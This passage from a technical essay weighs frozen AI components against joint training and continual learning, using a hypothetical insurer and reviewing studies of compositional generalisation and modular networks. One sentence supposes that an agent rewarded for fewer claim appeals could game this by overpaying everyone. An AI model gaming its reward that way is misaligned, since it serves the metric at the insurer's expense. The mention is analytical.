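If Sutton is right, the insurer's five components are a risky choice, because they reflect how people think a claim divides up. But his examples are all tasks with a goal that researchers knew in advance, such as winning at chess or transcribing speech correctly, so they are evidence about foreseen tasks. He also objects to human knowledge in the design, which is not quite the same as structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a built-in operation that applies the same small filter all over an image. A modular design that emerged from training would be consistent with his essay. Sutton is also talking about periods somewhat longer than a typical research project, so an insurer that needs a working system by next spring may reasonably take the short-term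 gain from building in human knowledge.

Large language models also changed the economics of specialised services. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that Drexler had missed the importance of *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Barnett had read Drexler's report as describing developers who train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. He used invented figures to show how wasteful that would be. If automating each task costs \$1 trillion, then 100 tasks cost \$100 trillion. If a general model costs \$999 billion and each adaptation costs \$1 billion, the first task still costs \$1 trillion, but all 100 cost about \$1.1 trillion.

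On those figures, a task that nobody planned for costs a thousandth as much to add once the general model exists. Barnett still expected specialised models, because a small one is cheaper to run. Translation could use a heavily compressed model, while running a company might need a very general one. However, most of these models would be derived from a few base models, and a fault in a base model could appear in every model derived from it. If the insurer's transcriber, translator and letter writer all come from one base model, they may all misread the same regional expression, and none will catch the others' mistake.

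Barnett's argument supports broad training more than joint training of the finished system. An insurer could adapt five copies of a foundation model separately, freeze them, connect them through ordinary text, and still get most of the savings he describes.

### Training services through one another

A commenter on Shah's summary asked why developers should have to choose between separate services and joint training. Suppose a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator all use the output of one service that models language. Each of the three could pass its errors back to the language service through the chain rule, and the language service would adjust its representation to suit them. The services would keep their separate functions but be trained jointly. Some steps, such as a choice between two tools, have no derivative, so the commenter suggested handling them with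 a *stochastic computation graph*, a formalism for estimating how random choices inside a system affect its final error.

On this view, joint training is a matter of degree, since developers can train some groups of services together and keep others apart. Shah broadly agreed, but was concerned that the shared representation would become increasingly specialised to the services that use it and harder for people to interpret. Drexler's scheme also leaves room for joint training. He writes that components can be distinct and still deeply integrated in their algorithms and representations, and he lists end-to-end learning within structured systems as a subject for further study.

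Partial joint training still makes testing harder. If the insurer retrains the shared language service to fix errors in the translator, the classifier and the auto-correction start to receive different inputs, and their old test results no longer apply. It would help to know in advance which services have enough in common to justify joint training. Another commenter proposed an experiment that would connect the inner layers of two networks that do different tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, and measure how much weight training gives to the connections. Weights near zero would suggest that the two tasks have little in common.

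### Learning after release

Drexler had pointed out that a system trained by reinforcement learning can run without further updates. Shah answered that safety researchers mostly worry about systems that learn or plan while they run. Developers might train a system to learn new tasks quickly, or keep updating it in use. Even a system with fixed parameters could do something similar if it had an external memory and had learned to plan. Language-model agents with fixed parameters now routinely do this by keeping notes and revising their plans.

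Shah still found the distinction between learning and competence useful. He thought Drexler's scheme was most convincing if competence in a field requires experience in that field. A service would then have to try dangerous things, and fail at them, before it became good at them. He later added that a system could also learn by reading, such as genetics from textbooks, and that people might not notice. If competence always takes practice, a fixed system also cannot do an unforeseen task until someone has trained it, but if a system can learn from a manual, it might succeed on its first attempt.

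In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning from experience will be the main route to better AI. They attribute the generality of language models to training on human text and expert examples. But they expect superhuman abilities to come from agents that learn mostly from their own experience, since human data cannot contain discoveries that no human has made. Such an agent would have a long stream of experience instead of the short, separate conversations that today's models have. It would act on its environment, observe the results and receive rewards based on them, and it would plan using what it had learned about the consequences of its actions.

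For the insurer, this might mean an agent that follows a claim for months and learns from how it ends, such as whether the claimant appeals and wins. The outcome provides information that nobody checking the first letter could have had. It is also a risky reward, because an agent could reduce appeals by overpaying everyone.

Drexler could accept much of this programme, since his fleets of cars also learn from experience. The conflict is over the continuous stream, in which the agent itself changes as it gains experience. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed developed a theoretical reason for this continual change, the *big world hypothesis*, which Javed presented in a talk described by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best *policy*,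 which specifies what to do in each situation, or the best *value function*, which specifies how well each situation can be expected to turn out. It should keep adapting its limited knowledge to the part of the world it is in.

A hypothetical delivery robot works in a city of 100 districts but can store the map of only one. It spends 30 days in each district and needs one day to learn the map. With a fixed map, it would have the right map in one district out of 100. If it overwrites the map whenever it moves, it will have the right one on 29 days out of 30. The city never changes in this example, so overwriting helps only because the robot's memory is too small to hold every map.

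*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as part of the environment it inhabits, so an agent of any size faces a world larger than itself. Under this account, giving the robot more memory would not remove the problem. Earlier versions of the theory put an explicit limit on the agent, which can be arbitrary and may reduce the benefit of a larger agent. In the paper's tests on an artificial problem, deep nonlinear networks, the type that practical systems use, struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. So even if continual adaptation is the best use of limited capacity, the usual networks may be bad at it.

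On its first day in a new district, the robot gains nothing from learning during use. Similarly, this learning might help the insurer with the second and third claims of a new type, but performance on the first depends on how well the system generalises from what it already knows, unless it can learn enough while working on that claim.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so approximations of it need continuous updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their view is stronger than that of Behdin and colleagues, who make exceptions for some systems, and it seems too strong for small, well-defined worlds. Go programs learned from games they played against themselves,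 which worked because a computer can simulate Go exactly. Motor insurance is harder to simulate, though much of it consists of written rules.

### A drifting quantity

A standard problem in statistics shows how quickly a frozen estimate can go out of date. Suppose the rule checker uses the going price of garage labour to spot inflated repair bills. At each step the true price changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance 0.01, and then an invoice arrives showing the price with a random error of variance 1.

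Let the insurer's estimate be exactly right at the start and then freeze it. The price changes are independent, so their variances add up, and after $t$ steps the expected squared error is

$$E_t = 0.01\,t$$

A tracker instead moves its estimate $m$ part of the way towards each new invoice $y_t$:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

Let $P$ be the tracker's expected squared error once it has settled down. Before the next invoice, drift raises the error to $P+0.01$. The best way to combine an estimate of error variance $A$ with an independent observation of variance 1 leaves an error of $A/(A+1)$. In the settled state this must bring the error back to $P$:

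$$P=\frac{P+0.01}{P+1.01}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P^2+0.01P-0.01=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad P\approx 0.095$$

The best value of $K$ is also about 0.095, so the tracker moves its estimate roughly a tenth of the way towards each invoice. The table compares the frozen estimate with an optimal tracker that also starts from the exact value, and with a naive learner that takes the latest invoice as its estimate.

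| Steps | Frozen estimate | Optimal tracker | Latest invoice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 1 |

After about ten steps, the frozen estimate is worse than the tracker will ever be. In general, this takes about $\sqrt{r/q}$ steps when drift is slow, where $q$ is the drift variance and $r$ is the noise variance. If the price's drift variance were a hundredth as large, it would take about 100 steps. With the original drift, the naive learner does worse than the frozen estimate for the first 99 steps, so learning during use can easily be worse than not learning when the feedback is noisy.

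The example favours the tracker in several ways. The optimal tracker is given both variances and receives an observation at every step, and nobody falsifies those observations. An insurer may wait months to learn that a payment was wrong, and some of its invoices come from people who want to mislead it. The tracker also has only one number to learn, so learning it cannot damage anything else. Finally, the price drifts smoothly. After a sudden change like the new whiplash tariff, this tracker would need about seven observations to correct half of the error, while someone who had read the regulations could correct all of it at once.

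The comparison is also unfair to Drexler, who never proposed freezing an estimate permanently. If the insurer runs the tracker centrally and releases its latest estimate every ten steps, the error rises from 0.095 to 0.185 between releases and averages 0.14. That average is much closer to the tracker's error than to the error of a frozen estimate.

### Long contexts in place of parameter changes

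The tracker's formula and its value of $K$ never change. It adapts by changing one stored number, which the insurer could keep in a memory or include in the model's context. Defenders of fixed parameters can likewise reply to the case for learning during use that a model does not need to change its parameters if it can take in enough of its recent experience with each request. A thousand corrections of 200 words each come to 200,000 words, and some current models can read more than that at once. Dherin and colleagues derived an equivalence between context and weight changes, which gives this reply some support.

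Of the writers in this debate, Drexler comes closest to this position, but he relies on shared updates for most new learning, so he does not claim that a long context is enough. In his remark about external memory, Shah accepts the factual part of the reply, that a system can learn with fixed parameters, but he meant the remark as a warning.

The reply has practical limits. In a standard transformer, the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the context's length, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to be able to use what it reads. A thousand written corrections may teach it the insurer's rules on courtesy cars, but it is less clear that a thousand sketches would teach it to judge right of way if its training left it poor at reading diagrams. As the context grows, new instructions can also displace old ones,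 which is a form of forgetting.

Drexler's reason for fixing components was that a tested version would stay the same. Long contexts weaken this reason, because the better they substitute for changing a component's parameters, the less freezing those parameters guarantees about its behaviour.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of fixed components, joint training and learning during use give different answers to six questions:

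1. Can a system recombine known components to do tasks that nobody trained it on?
2. Does building modules into a network help it generalise, or does training find a better structure when engineers leave the network undivided?
3. Can the coordinator stay narrow, or does it need a broad understanding of the world to assign unfamiliar work?
4. How well does a system that no longer learns cope when conditions change?
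5. Can developers confine later learning to known tasks without changing the system's behaviour elsewhere or making it less robust?
6. Do updates between releases come soon enough for cases that nobody foresaw, or does the system have to learn while it is handling them?

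## Can known components be recombined for tasks never trained on?

Suppose the insurer has counted how often its system settles claims wrongly. It found 3 errors per 100 written claims in English, 5 per 100 phone claims in English and 4 per 100 claims sent by letter in Polish. Nobody has yet phoned in a claim in Polish.

| Errors per 100 claims | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| In writing | 3 | 4 |
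| By phone | 5 | ? |

If speech and translation each contribute their own errors, the missing number follows from the other three. Speech adds 2 errors and Polish adds 1, so a hundred Polish phone calls should produce 6. With $r_i$ for the effect of row $i$ and $c_j$ for the effect of column $j$,

$$y_{ij}=r_i+c_j\quad\Rightarrow\quad y_{22}=y_{21}+y_{12}-y_{11}=5+4-3=6$$

But speech and translation may interact, because a translator trained on letters may cope badly with spoken sentences. The formula then needs an extra term, $y_{ij}=r_i+c_j+s_{ij}$, and the three known cells contain no information about $s_{22}$. The true figure could be 6 or 40. If the effects multiplied, it would be $5\times 4/3\approx 6.7$. To predict the fourth cell, the insurer has to know how the elements combine, and three cells are too few to check this. A larger table has cells to spare for checking. For example,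 a three-by-three additive table has five free numbers, so once five suitably placed cells are known, a sixth can be used to test whether the effects add.

A neural network trained on some combinations and then used on others has the same problem, but it has to learn the elements as well as the rule.

### Tasks made from a stock of modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built artificial tasks by combining up to $K$ modules from a stock of $M$. The modules were parts of the tasks, and the learner was a single ordinary network with no modules built in.

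Each task has a recipe $z$, a list of $M$ numbers that specifies which modules the task uses and how strongly. A composition operator turns the recipe into a function from inputs to outputs. Redhardt and colleagues require that different recipes give different tasks, and that the length of the shortest program for the operator grows less than exponentially with $K$. The second requirement rules out families in which every combination has its own arbitrary answer, like a table with an unrelated $s_{ij}$ in every cell.

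Their definition of compositional generalisation compares two averages. Let $\ell(\theta,z)$ be the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the task with recipe $z$. Let $p$ be the distribution over all tasks, and $p_{\text{train}}$ a distribution over a limited set of them, whose number grows less than exponentially with $K$. A model generalises compositionally if some such training set exists for which

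$$\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\text{train}}}\,\ell(\theta,z)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,\ell(\theta,z)$$

In words, any parameters that do as well as possible on the training tasks also do so on all the tasks. This is stricter than the experiments' measure, which was how one trained network performed on held-out tasks.

In the main family of tasks, each module is a matrix of weights $\Theta_m$, and the task is

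$$f_z(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m z_m\Theta_m x\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that all tasks share. The weights add, but the outputs generally do not. Take two modules with single weights of 3 and −2, an input of 1, and $\Omega=1$. Alone, the modules output 3 and 0. Together they output $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2)=1$, so a learner that added the outputs would be wrong. It has to find the level at which adding works.

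Redhardt and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. They held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks from training and scored the networks on those tasks by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions account for. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average.

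Networks generalised better when the researchers added modules, combined more modules in each task or held out fewer tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an $R^2$ above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than perceptrons. The same trends appeared in a grid world where an agent had to act on a combination of preferences.

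The theorem in the paper helps to explain why memorising need not win. For any allowed error $\varepsilon$, there is a perceptron that approximates the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}+M$$

The proof builds this network. One layer adds up the weights of the selected modules, using a number of neurons proportional to $M$. The next layers multiply the result by the input, using the identity $ab=\tfrac14\left[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\right]$ and approximating each square with short straight segments. The error falls with the square of the number of segments, which explains the $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the theorem. If each task uses six modules and the number of available modules doubles from 16 to 32, the number of possible selections rises from 8,008 to 906,192, while the number of neurons at most roughly doubles. The theorem shows that such a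 network exists, but whether training can be guaranteed to find it is an open question.

The researchers also varied how they told the network which task to perform. The table gives results for 16 modules, with up to three used per task. The middle columns show how accurately a linear formula can recover the recipe from the network's input and from its third hidden layer.

| What the network receives | Recipe from input ($R^2$) | Recipe from hidden layer ($R^2$) | Held-out tasks ($R^2$) |
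|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The recipe, rotated by a fixed matrix | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The recipe, scrambled by a reversible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The recipe, with ranges of values shuffled | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row is the closest to an unforeseen task, because nobody names the modules. The network still did well, and a linear formula could recover the recipe from its hidden layer. In networks that generalised poorly, the recipe faded from the deeper layers even when the network had been given it directly. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the types of prompt whose ingredients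 a linear formula could recover from their internal activity. This correlation does not show that encoding the ingredients this way causes the success.

### Which combinations training has to include

Every module has to appear somewhere in training. If the insurer has never processed a Polish claim, the Polish column is empty and no rule for combining modules can fill it.

The modules also have to appear in overlapping combinations, which is less obvious. Suppose one of the insurer's offices takes only English phone calls and another handles only Polish letters. Speech, writing, English and Polish have all appeared, but the insurer knows only the 5 and the 4. Even if it knows that effects add, it can conclude only that the two missing cells sum to 9. They might be 3 and 6, or 1 and 8, and both pairs fit everything the insurer has observed.

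Redhardt and colleagues call the missing requirement *connected support*. Training tasks meet it if every pair is linked by a chain of tasks in which each shares an element with the next. Without this, two different families of tasks can produce identical training data, so no learner is guaranteed to choose the right one. Adding written English claims to the insurer's records would connect the Polish letters to the English phone calls, because those claims share writing with the letters and English with the calls.

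In the experiments, leaving out a module or splitting the modules into separate groups impaired generalisation. Making a few modules rare also noticeably reduced it, but making a few much more common than the rest did no harm. A network can memorise the few tasks that use a rare module without learning what the module does in general.

### More images or more combinations

Image recognition provides a harder test, since the elements arrive mixed together in the pixels. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used pairs of concepts such as colour and shape. Each concept takes $n$ values, and each value appears in training with $k$ partners. For $n=3$ and $k=2$ the design looks like this:

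| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | test |
| Blue | test | train | train |
| Green | train | test | train |

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to name both concepts. It was nearly perfect on new images of the trained combinations, but its accuracy fell by 27–95% on the held-out ones, including about 78% for recognising digits in unfamiliar colours. Accuracy on one concept of the pair usually fell far less, by 3–17%. The conditions favoured the networks, because the researchers used the test combinations themselves to choose the best version of each.

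They then quadrupled the number of training images without adding combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% below accuracy on seen ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment used $k=1$. If every circle is red and every square is blue, colour and shape always change together, and the images contain no evidence about which label goes with which feature. Because the training support is disconnected, more images of the same combinations could not resolve this ambiguity.

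In a better comparison, researchers varied the diversity of the dataset while keeping its size fixed. Generalisation improved when they added more values for each concept or more combinations of the existing values. With under 10% of combinations in training, the networks learned misleading features and did no better than chance on the rest. Between roughly 25% and 75%, a linear classifier could identify both concepts from the network's internal features, and accuracy on unseen combinations reached 60–80%. Above 75%, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets, and the features were close to additive, so a red triangle's features were roughly a vector for red plus a vector for triangle.

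Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, $k=2$ is enough for perfect generalisation. The reasoning is the same as in the insurer's table. Writing $f$ for the feature vector of a combination,

$$f_{\text{red triangle}}=f_{\text{red square}}-f_{\text{blue square}}+f_{\text{blue triangle}}$$

and all three terms on the right come from training combinations. However large $n$ is, $2n$ combinations determine all $n^2$. The guarantee depends on the staggered pattern of the design as well as on the number two. With four colours and four shapes, one could pair the first two colours only with the first two shapes and the last two only with the last two. Every value would have two partners, but the groups would be disconnected and the guarantee would fail.

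The trained ResNet often failed despite having the right coverage, because its features were not additive. Large pretrained models came closer. The researchers tested CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They kept the models' parameters fixed and estimated one vector per concept value from $k=2$ combinations. For some concepts, including colour and background, the better model reached over 90% accuracy on unseen combinations, but no model was reliable on every concept. CLIP was stronger on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. When the researchers trained small classifiers on the fixed features, every pretrained model beat the networks trained from scratch and still improved with more combinations.

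### How the two results fit together

Redhardt and colleagues credit scale and Uselis and colleagues say that scale is not enough, but they use the word differently. Redhardt and colleagues scale up the data by adding new tasks, and so new combinations, which Uselis and colleagues would count as diversity. Both papers are consistent with the view that adding new combinations helps a good deal and adding more examples of old combinations helps little.

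The percentages are harder to reconcile, because the image networks needed about three quarters of all combinations, whereas the task networks could do without most of them. The difference may come from how many partners each element has. One percent of the 906,192 selections of six modules from 32 is about 9,000 tasks, and each module appears in about 1,700 of them. A colour in the three-by-three design appears with only two shapes. The image networks also faced a harder problem, because they had to work out the elements from pixels, while the task networks received the recipe in some form.

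For large models trained on web data, the size of the dataset is a poor guide to how many combinations of familiar concepts it contains. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in it. A "melted apple", for instance, is rare or absent.

Neither paper tests a system of separate fixed components. In such a system the coordinator combines the components explicitly, so no network has to learn the rule. The difficulty is then how the components interact. The insurer's five components allow 20 ordered pairs and 325 chains in which no component repeats, although most of these make no sense. If errors added up, testing the sensible pairs would be enough to predict how the longer chains perform. But these tests would miss faults that appear only when three components are combined.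 To reduce such faults, the engineers could train the rule checker on translated phone calls as well as typed forms, the kind of diversity that helped in both papers.

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) had earlier shown how much the choice of training combinations matters. Its test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard method for machine translation.

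When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Another network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. The results were much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions scored at most 20.8% on longer ones. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but used other verbs in every construction. The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

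The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%. The networks had seen turning left in context, because the action also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". "Jump" had no such connection to the rest of the language. Nothing in the data shows that it behaves like "walk", though a person would assume so. The case resembles the disconnected support that Redhardt and colleagues later described. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

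Lake and Baroni partly anticipated the objection. They added composed commands with "jump" to the training data and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that has the rule for "twice" should need no more than one composed example of each type, so they concluded that the network generalised gradually, from similar cases. Some errors support this. One network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

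Later work weakened the negative result but did not overturn it. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found that networks generalised considerably when the words were familiar and only their arrangement was new, but not as if they had learned a systematic rule. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. Researchers have since obtained good scores on SCAN with special architectures, additional training data and training methods that teach a network to learn new words.

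### Long multiplication and accumulating errors

Large language models revived the question, because they train on so much text that few words or operations are new to them. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested them on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even after training on step-by-step solutions.

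Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of steps and checked which parts of the graph had occurred in training. The model's correct answers tended to involve sequences of steps that it had seen before. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in the working. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was matching familiar patterns rather than applying the procedure.

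They also argued that long problems are inherently difficult for such models. If each step has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, and errors do not cancel, the chance of getting all $n$ steps right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

At an error rate of $\varepsilon = 1\%$ per step, the chance of getting every step right is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. This calculation assumes that nobody checks the steps. Suppose a system computes each step three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the error rate per step falls to about $3\varepsilon^2$, or 0.03%, and the chance of success rises to 97% for 100 steps and 74% for 1,000.

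*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system in which language-model agents split a problem into smaller parts, and the system votes on each split, each small answer and each recombination. It solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. So the limit that Dziri and colleagues identified applied to a single unchecked attempt, and a suitable arrangement of fixed models can overcome it, though voting helps less when the copies make the same mistakes.

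Small models working on their own still show some of the old pattern. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), models with 8 and 14 billion parameters got 76% and 81% of two-digit multiplications right. When the researchers corrupted a partial product in the working, the larger model's answer followed the change only 45.6% of the time, so the written steps often did not determine the result. Success also varies with subject. *Composition Collapse* (2026), whose tests include a 7-billion-parameter model, supplied all the necessary facts in the prompt and found accuracy of 94–97% on chains of spatial relations, 73–79% on family relations and 0% on chains of numerical offsets. Neither result is evidence about the strongest models.

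### New sequences of visual operations

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) gives much finer control over what a model has been trained on. A program places coloured objects on a grid and moves, rotates, crops, duplicates or otherwise changes them in a sequence of operations. There are 28 operations, so sequences of five give about 17 million possible tasks. The model receives the original grid and the sequence, and must produce the resulting grid.

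Four types of small network, each with about a million parameters, were trained from scratch on 100,000 examples per experiment. The best reached 81% on pairs of operations from its training data, but none exceeded 0.1% on new pairs of the same operations. After training on single operations and pairs, the networks scored 4–8% on sequences of three. A common error was to perform an operation from training instead of the one requested. More examples and longer training did not help. This fits what Uselis and colleagues found, because the extra examples used the same sequences. The networks often did better on changes to the scene, scoring 79–90% with three or four objects instead of one or two.

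The researchers also gave large language models five worked examples and a new problem. The table shows how many of 50 problems two of these models solved when the prompt named the operations.

| Problem | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that the examples include | 39 | 19 |
| A new pair, after single operations and pairs | 14 | 4 |
| A new pair, after pairs only | 11 | 0 |
| A longer new sequence | 24 | 6 |

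Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues see the drop as a fundamental gap in reasoning, which seems too strong. Five examples may not reveal the details of every operation. For instance, one operation turns colour 7 into colour 8, which a name like "change colour" does not specify. Gemini also did better on the longer sequences than on new pairs, which would be strange if recombination were the only obstacle. Each model had one attempt at each problem, and newer models have since replaced both.

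### Finding the combination in the first place

SCAN and COGITAO both supply the operations in the right order. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue that this leaves out much of the difficulty of a new problem. They also criticise tests in which the operations hardly affect one another, and tests that treat longer sequences as the main sign of generalisation.

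In their alternative, TranSGrid, a model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns one into the other. Moves shift or swap rows and columns, or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one. Any series that works counts as correct. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers, with 1 to 88 million parameters, on 30 million puzzles whose reference solutions had up to nine moves.

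The largest model solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test set, 55.3% of the TranSGrid puzzles and 15.8% of the hardest third. The reference solutions in that third have 9 to 12 moves, so part of the drop comes from length. But length does not explain all of it, since a substantial gap remained among puzzles no longer than those in training.

The researchers then simplified the puzzles in two ways. When they confined the moves in the shorter puzzles to separate parts of the board, the largest model's score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, close to its score on the ordinary test. The effects of such moves simply add, as in the insurer's table. When they instead supplied every move except the last, the score rose only to 65.3%, or to 78.4% if a puzzle counted as solved when any of eight attempts was correct. The evidence that interaction between moves makes recombination hard is therefore stronger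 than the evidence that having to find the moves does. All seven models were small and trained only on these puzzles, so a large general model might have less trouble with either difficulty.

An unforeseen insurance claim can involve both difficulties. The Polish caller does not specify a chain of components, so the coordinator has to work one out from the call. Even with the right chain, there will be more errors than the 6 per 100 claims predicted from the insurer's table if the translator cannot handle speech.

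## Does building modules into a network improve generalisation?

Redhardt and colleagues trained ordinary networks on enough combinations of a task's parts that the networks learned to recombine them. Engineers who already know the parts could instead build a module for each part into the network, which might reduce the number of training combinations needed.

### How a modular network works

In a *modular network*, the modules are smaller networks, each with its own parameters. A *router* gives module $m$ a weight $p_m$, and the system adds up the modules' weighted outputs $\hat{y}_m$:

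$$\hat{y}=\sum_m p_m\,\hat{y}_m$$

For example, a network might have to add or multiply two numbers, depending on a third input. Given 3 and 4, its addition module outputs 7 and its multiplication module outputs 12. If the router gives all the weight to the multiplication module, the network outputs 12. If the router splits the weight evenly, the network outputs 9.5, which is wrong for both operations.

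The router can be a hand-written rule or a trained network. Many large language models contain a *mixture of experts*, in which a learned router sends each input to a few of many modules. Modules can also run in sequence, with one module's output as the next one's input.

Engineers can decide what each module does, let a division of work emerge as the modules train together, or train each module separately and freeze it before connecting it to the rest. Most controlled experiments use modules trained together, so their results apply only indirectly to the insurer's separately trained components.

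### Modules in a tree or a chain

How modules are connected can matter more than whether a network has them. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) studied *neural module networks*, which assemble modules into a different network for each question. The test, SQOOP, shows an image of five scattered letters and digits and asks a question such as whether a D is to the left of a G. The 36 characters and four relations allow 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each character named first in a training question was always paired with the same second character, and the test questions used all the other pairs. Every version had a million training examples, so they differed in variety but not in size.

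To check whether a D is left of a G in an image, a tree layout uses one module to look for the D, another to look for the G, and a third to compare their outputs. In a chain, the module for the D passes its output to the module for the G, which passes its own to the module for "left of". On the hardest version of the task, where training left out some pairs, the tree made almost no mistakes. MAC and FiLM, two general-purpose networks for visual reasoning, got 13.7% and 34.7% of the answers wrong. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training included every pair.

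Badly connected modules were therefore worse than none, probably because of the input each module receives. In the tree, the module for the G receives the same image features whatever the other character is, so a new pair doesn't change its input. In the chain, it receives the output of the module for the D, which is new to it if the two characters never appeared together in training. The insurer's translator has the same problem when it receives a phone call after training on letters.

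Bahdanau and colleagues also left part of the design to training. In one experiment, the network chose between the tree and the chain. When it started with a 90% probability on the tree, it kept the tree and its error was under 0.5%. When it started at 10%, it stayed with the chain and its error was 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but made each module learn which word of the question to respond to. The average error was 27% when each character had one partner in the training questions, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. A little more variety in the training questions therefore made most of the earlier hand design unnecessary.

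*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) introduces SyncNet, which has to learn its modules' roles and does much worse than the hand-built tree. Its modules each take part of the image and exchange messages over a shared channel. On the hardest version of SQOOP, SyncNet answered 72.9% of the new questions correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model tested in the paper. When all the modules shared one set of recurrent weights, the score fell to 67.0%, though that network also had fewer parameters.

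The comparison is weak evidence that modular networks beat undivided ones, because it did not include MAC, which averaged about 86% on the same version in the 2018 experiments. On another test, which asks about relations between objects but holds out no combinations, SyncNet scored 91.9% and FiLM 95.5%.

### How finely to divide the work

A designer must also decide how much each module should cover. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) tested this with questions about handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and lighting, which gave 450 combinations. A network could have one module for all questions, one for each group of questions, such as those about colour, or one for each value, such as red. One module per group worked best, and some of the gaps between designs were about 15 percentage points. Dividing the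 first stage of the network, which extracts features from the image, helped most, although earlier designs had rarely divided it. These conclusions held with ten times as many images of the same combinations, so a shortage of examples does not explain why one module per value did worse.

The researchers then modified a leading neural module network for CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of questions about three-dimensional scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. They replaced its shared first stage with one for each of eight groups of questions. Accuracy on the new combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. If a fraction $q$ of the questions involve new combinations, the change raises overall accuracy only when

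$$4.1\,q>3.6\,(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q>0.47$$

Few systems in use meet new combinations nearly half the time. The division would still make sense if mistakes on unusual cases did much more harm than mistakes on ordinary ones. The average also hides large differences between questions. Accuracy at naming an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%, but accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same shape fell from 89% to 79%. In all these experiments, the researchers gave the network the correct layout for each question.

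### Why learned modules often fail to specialise

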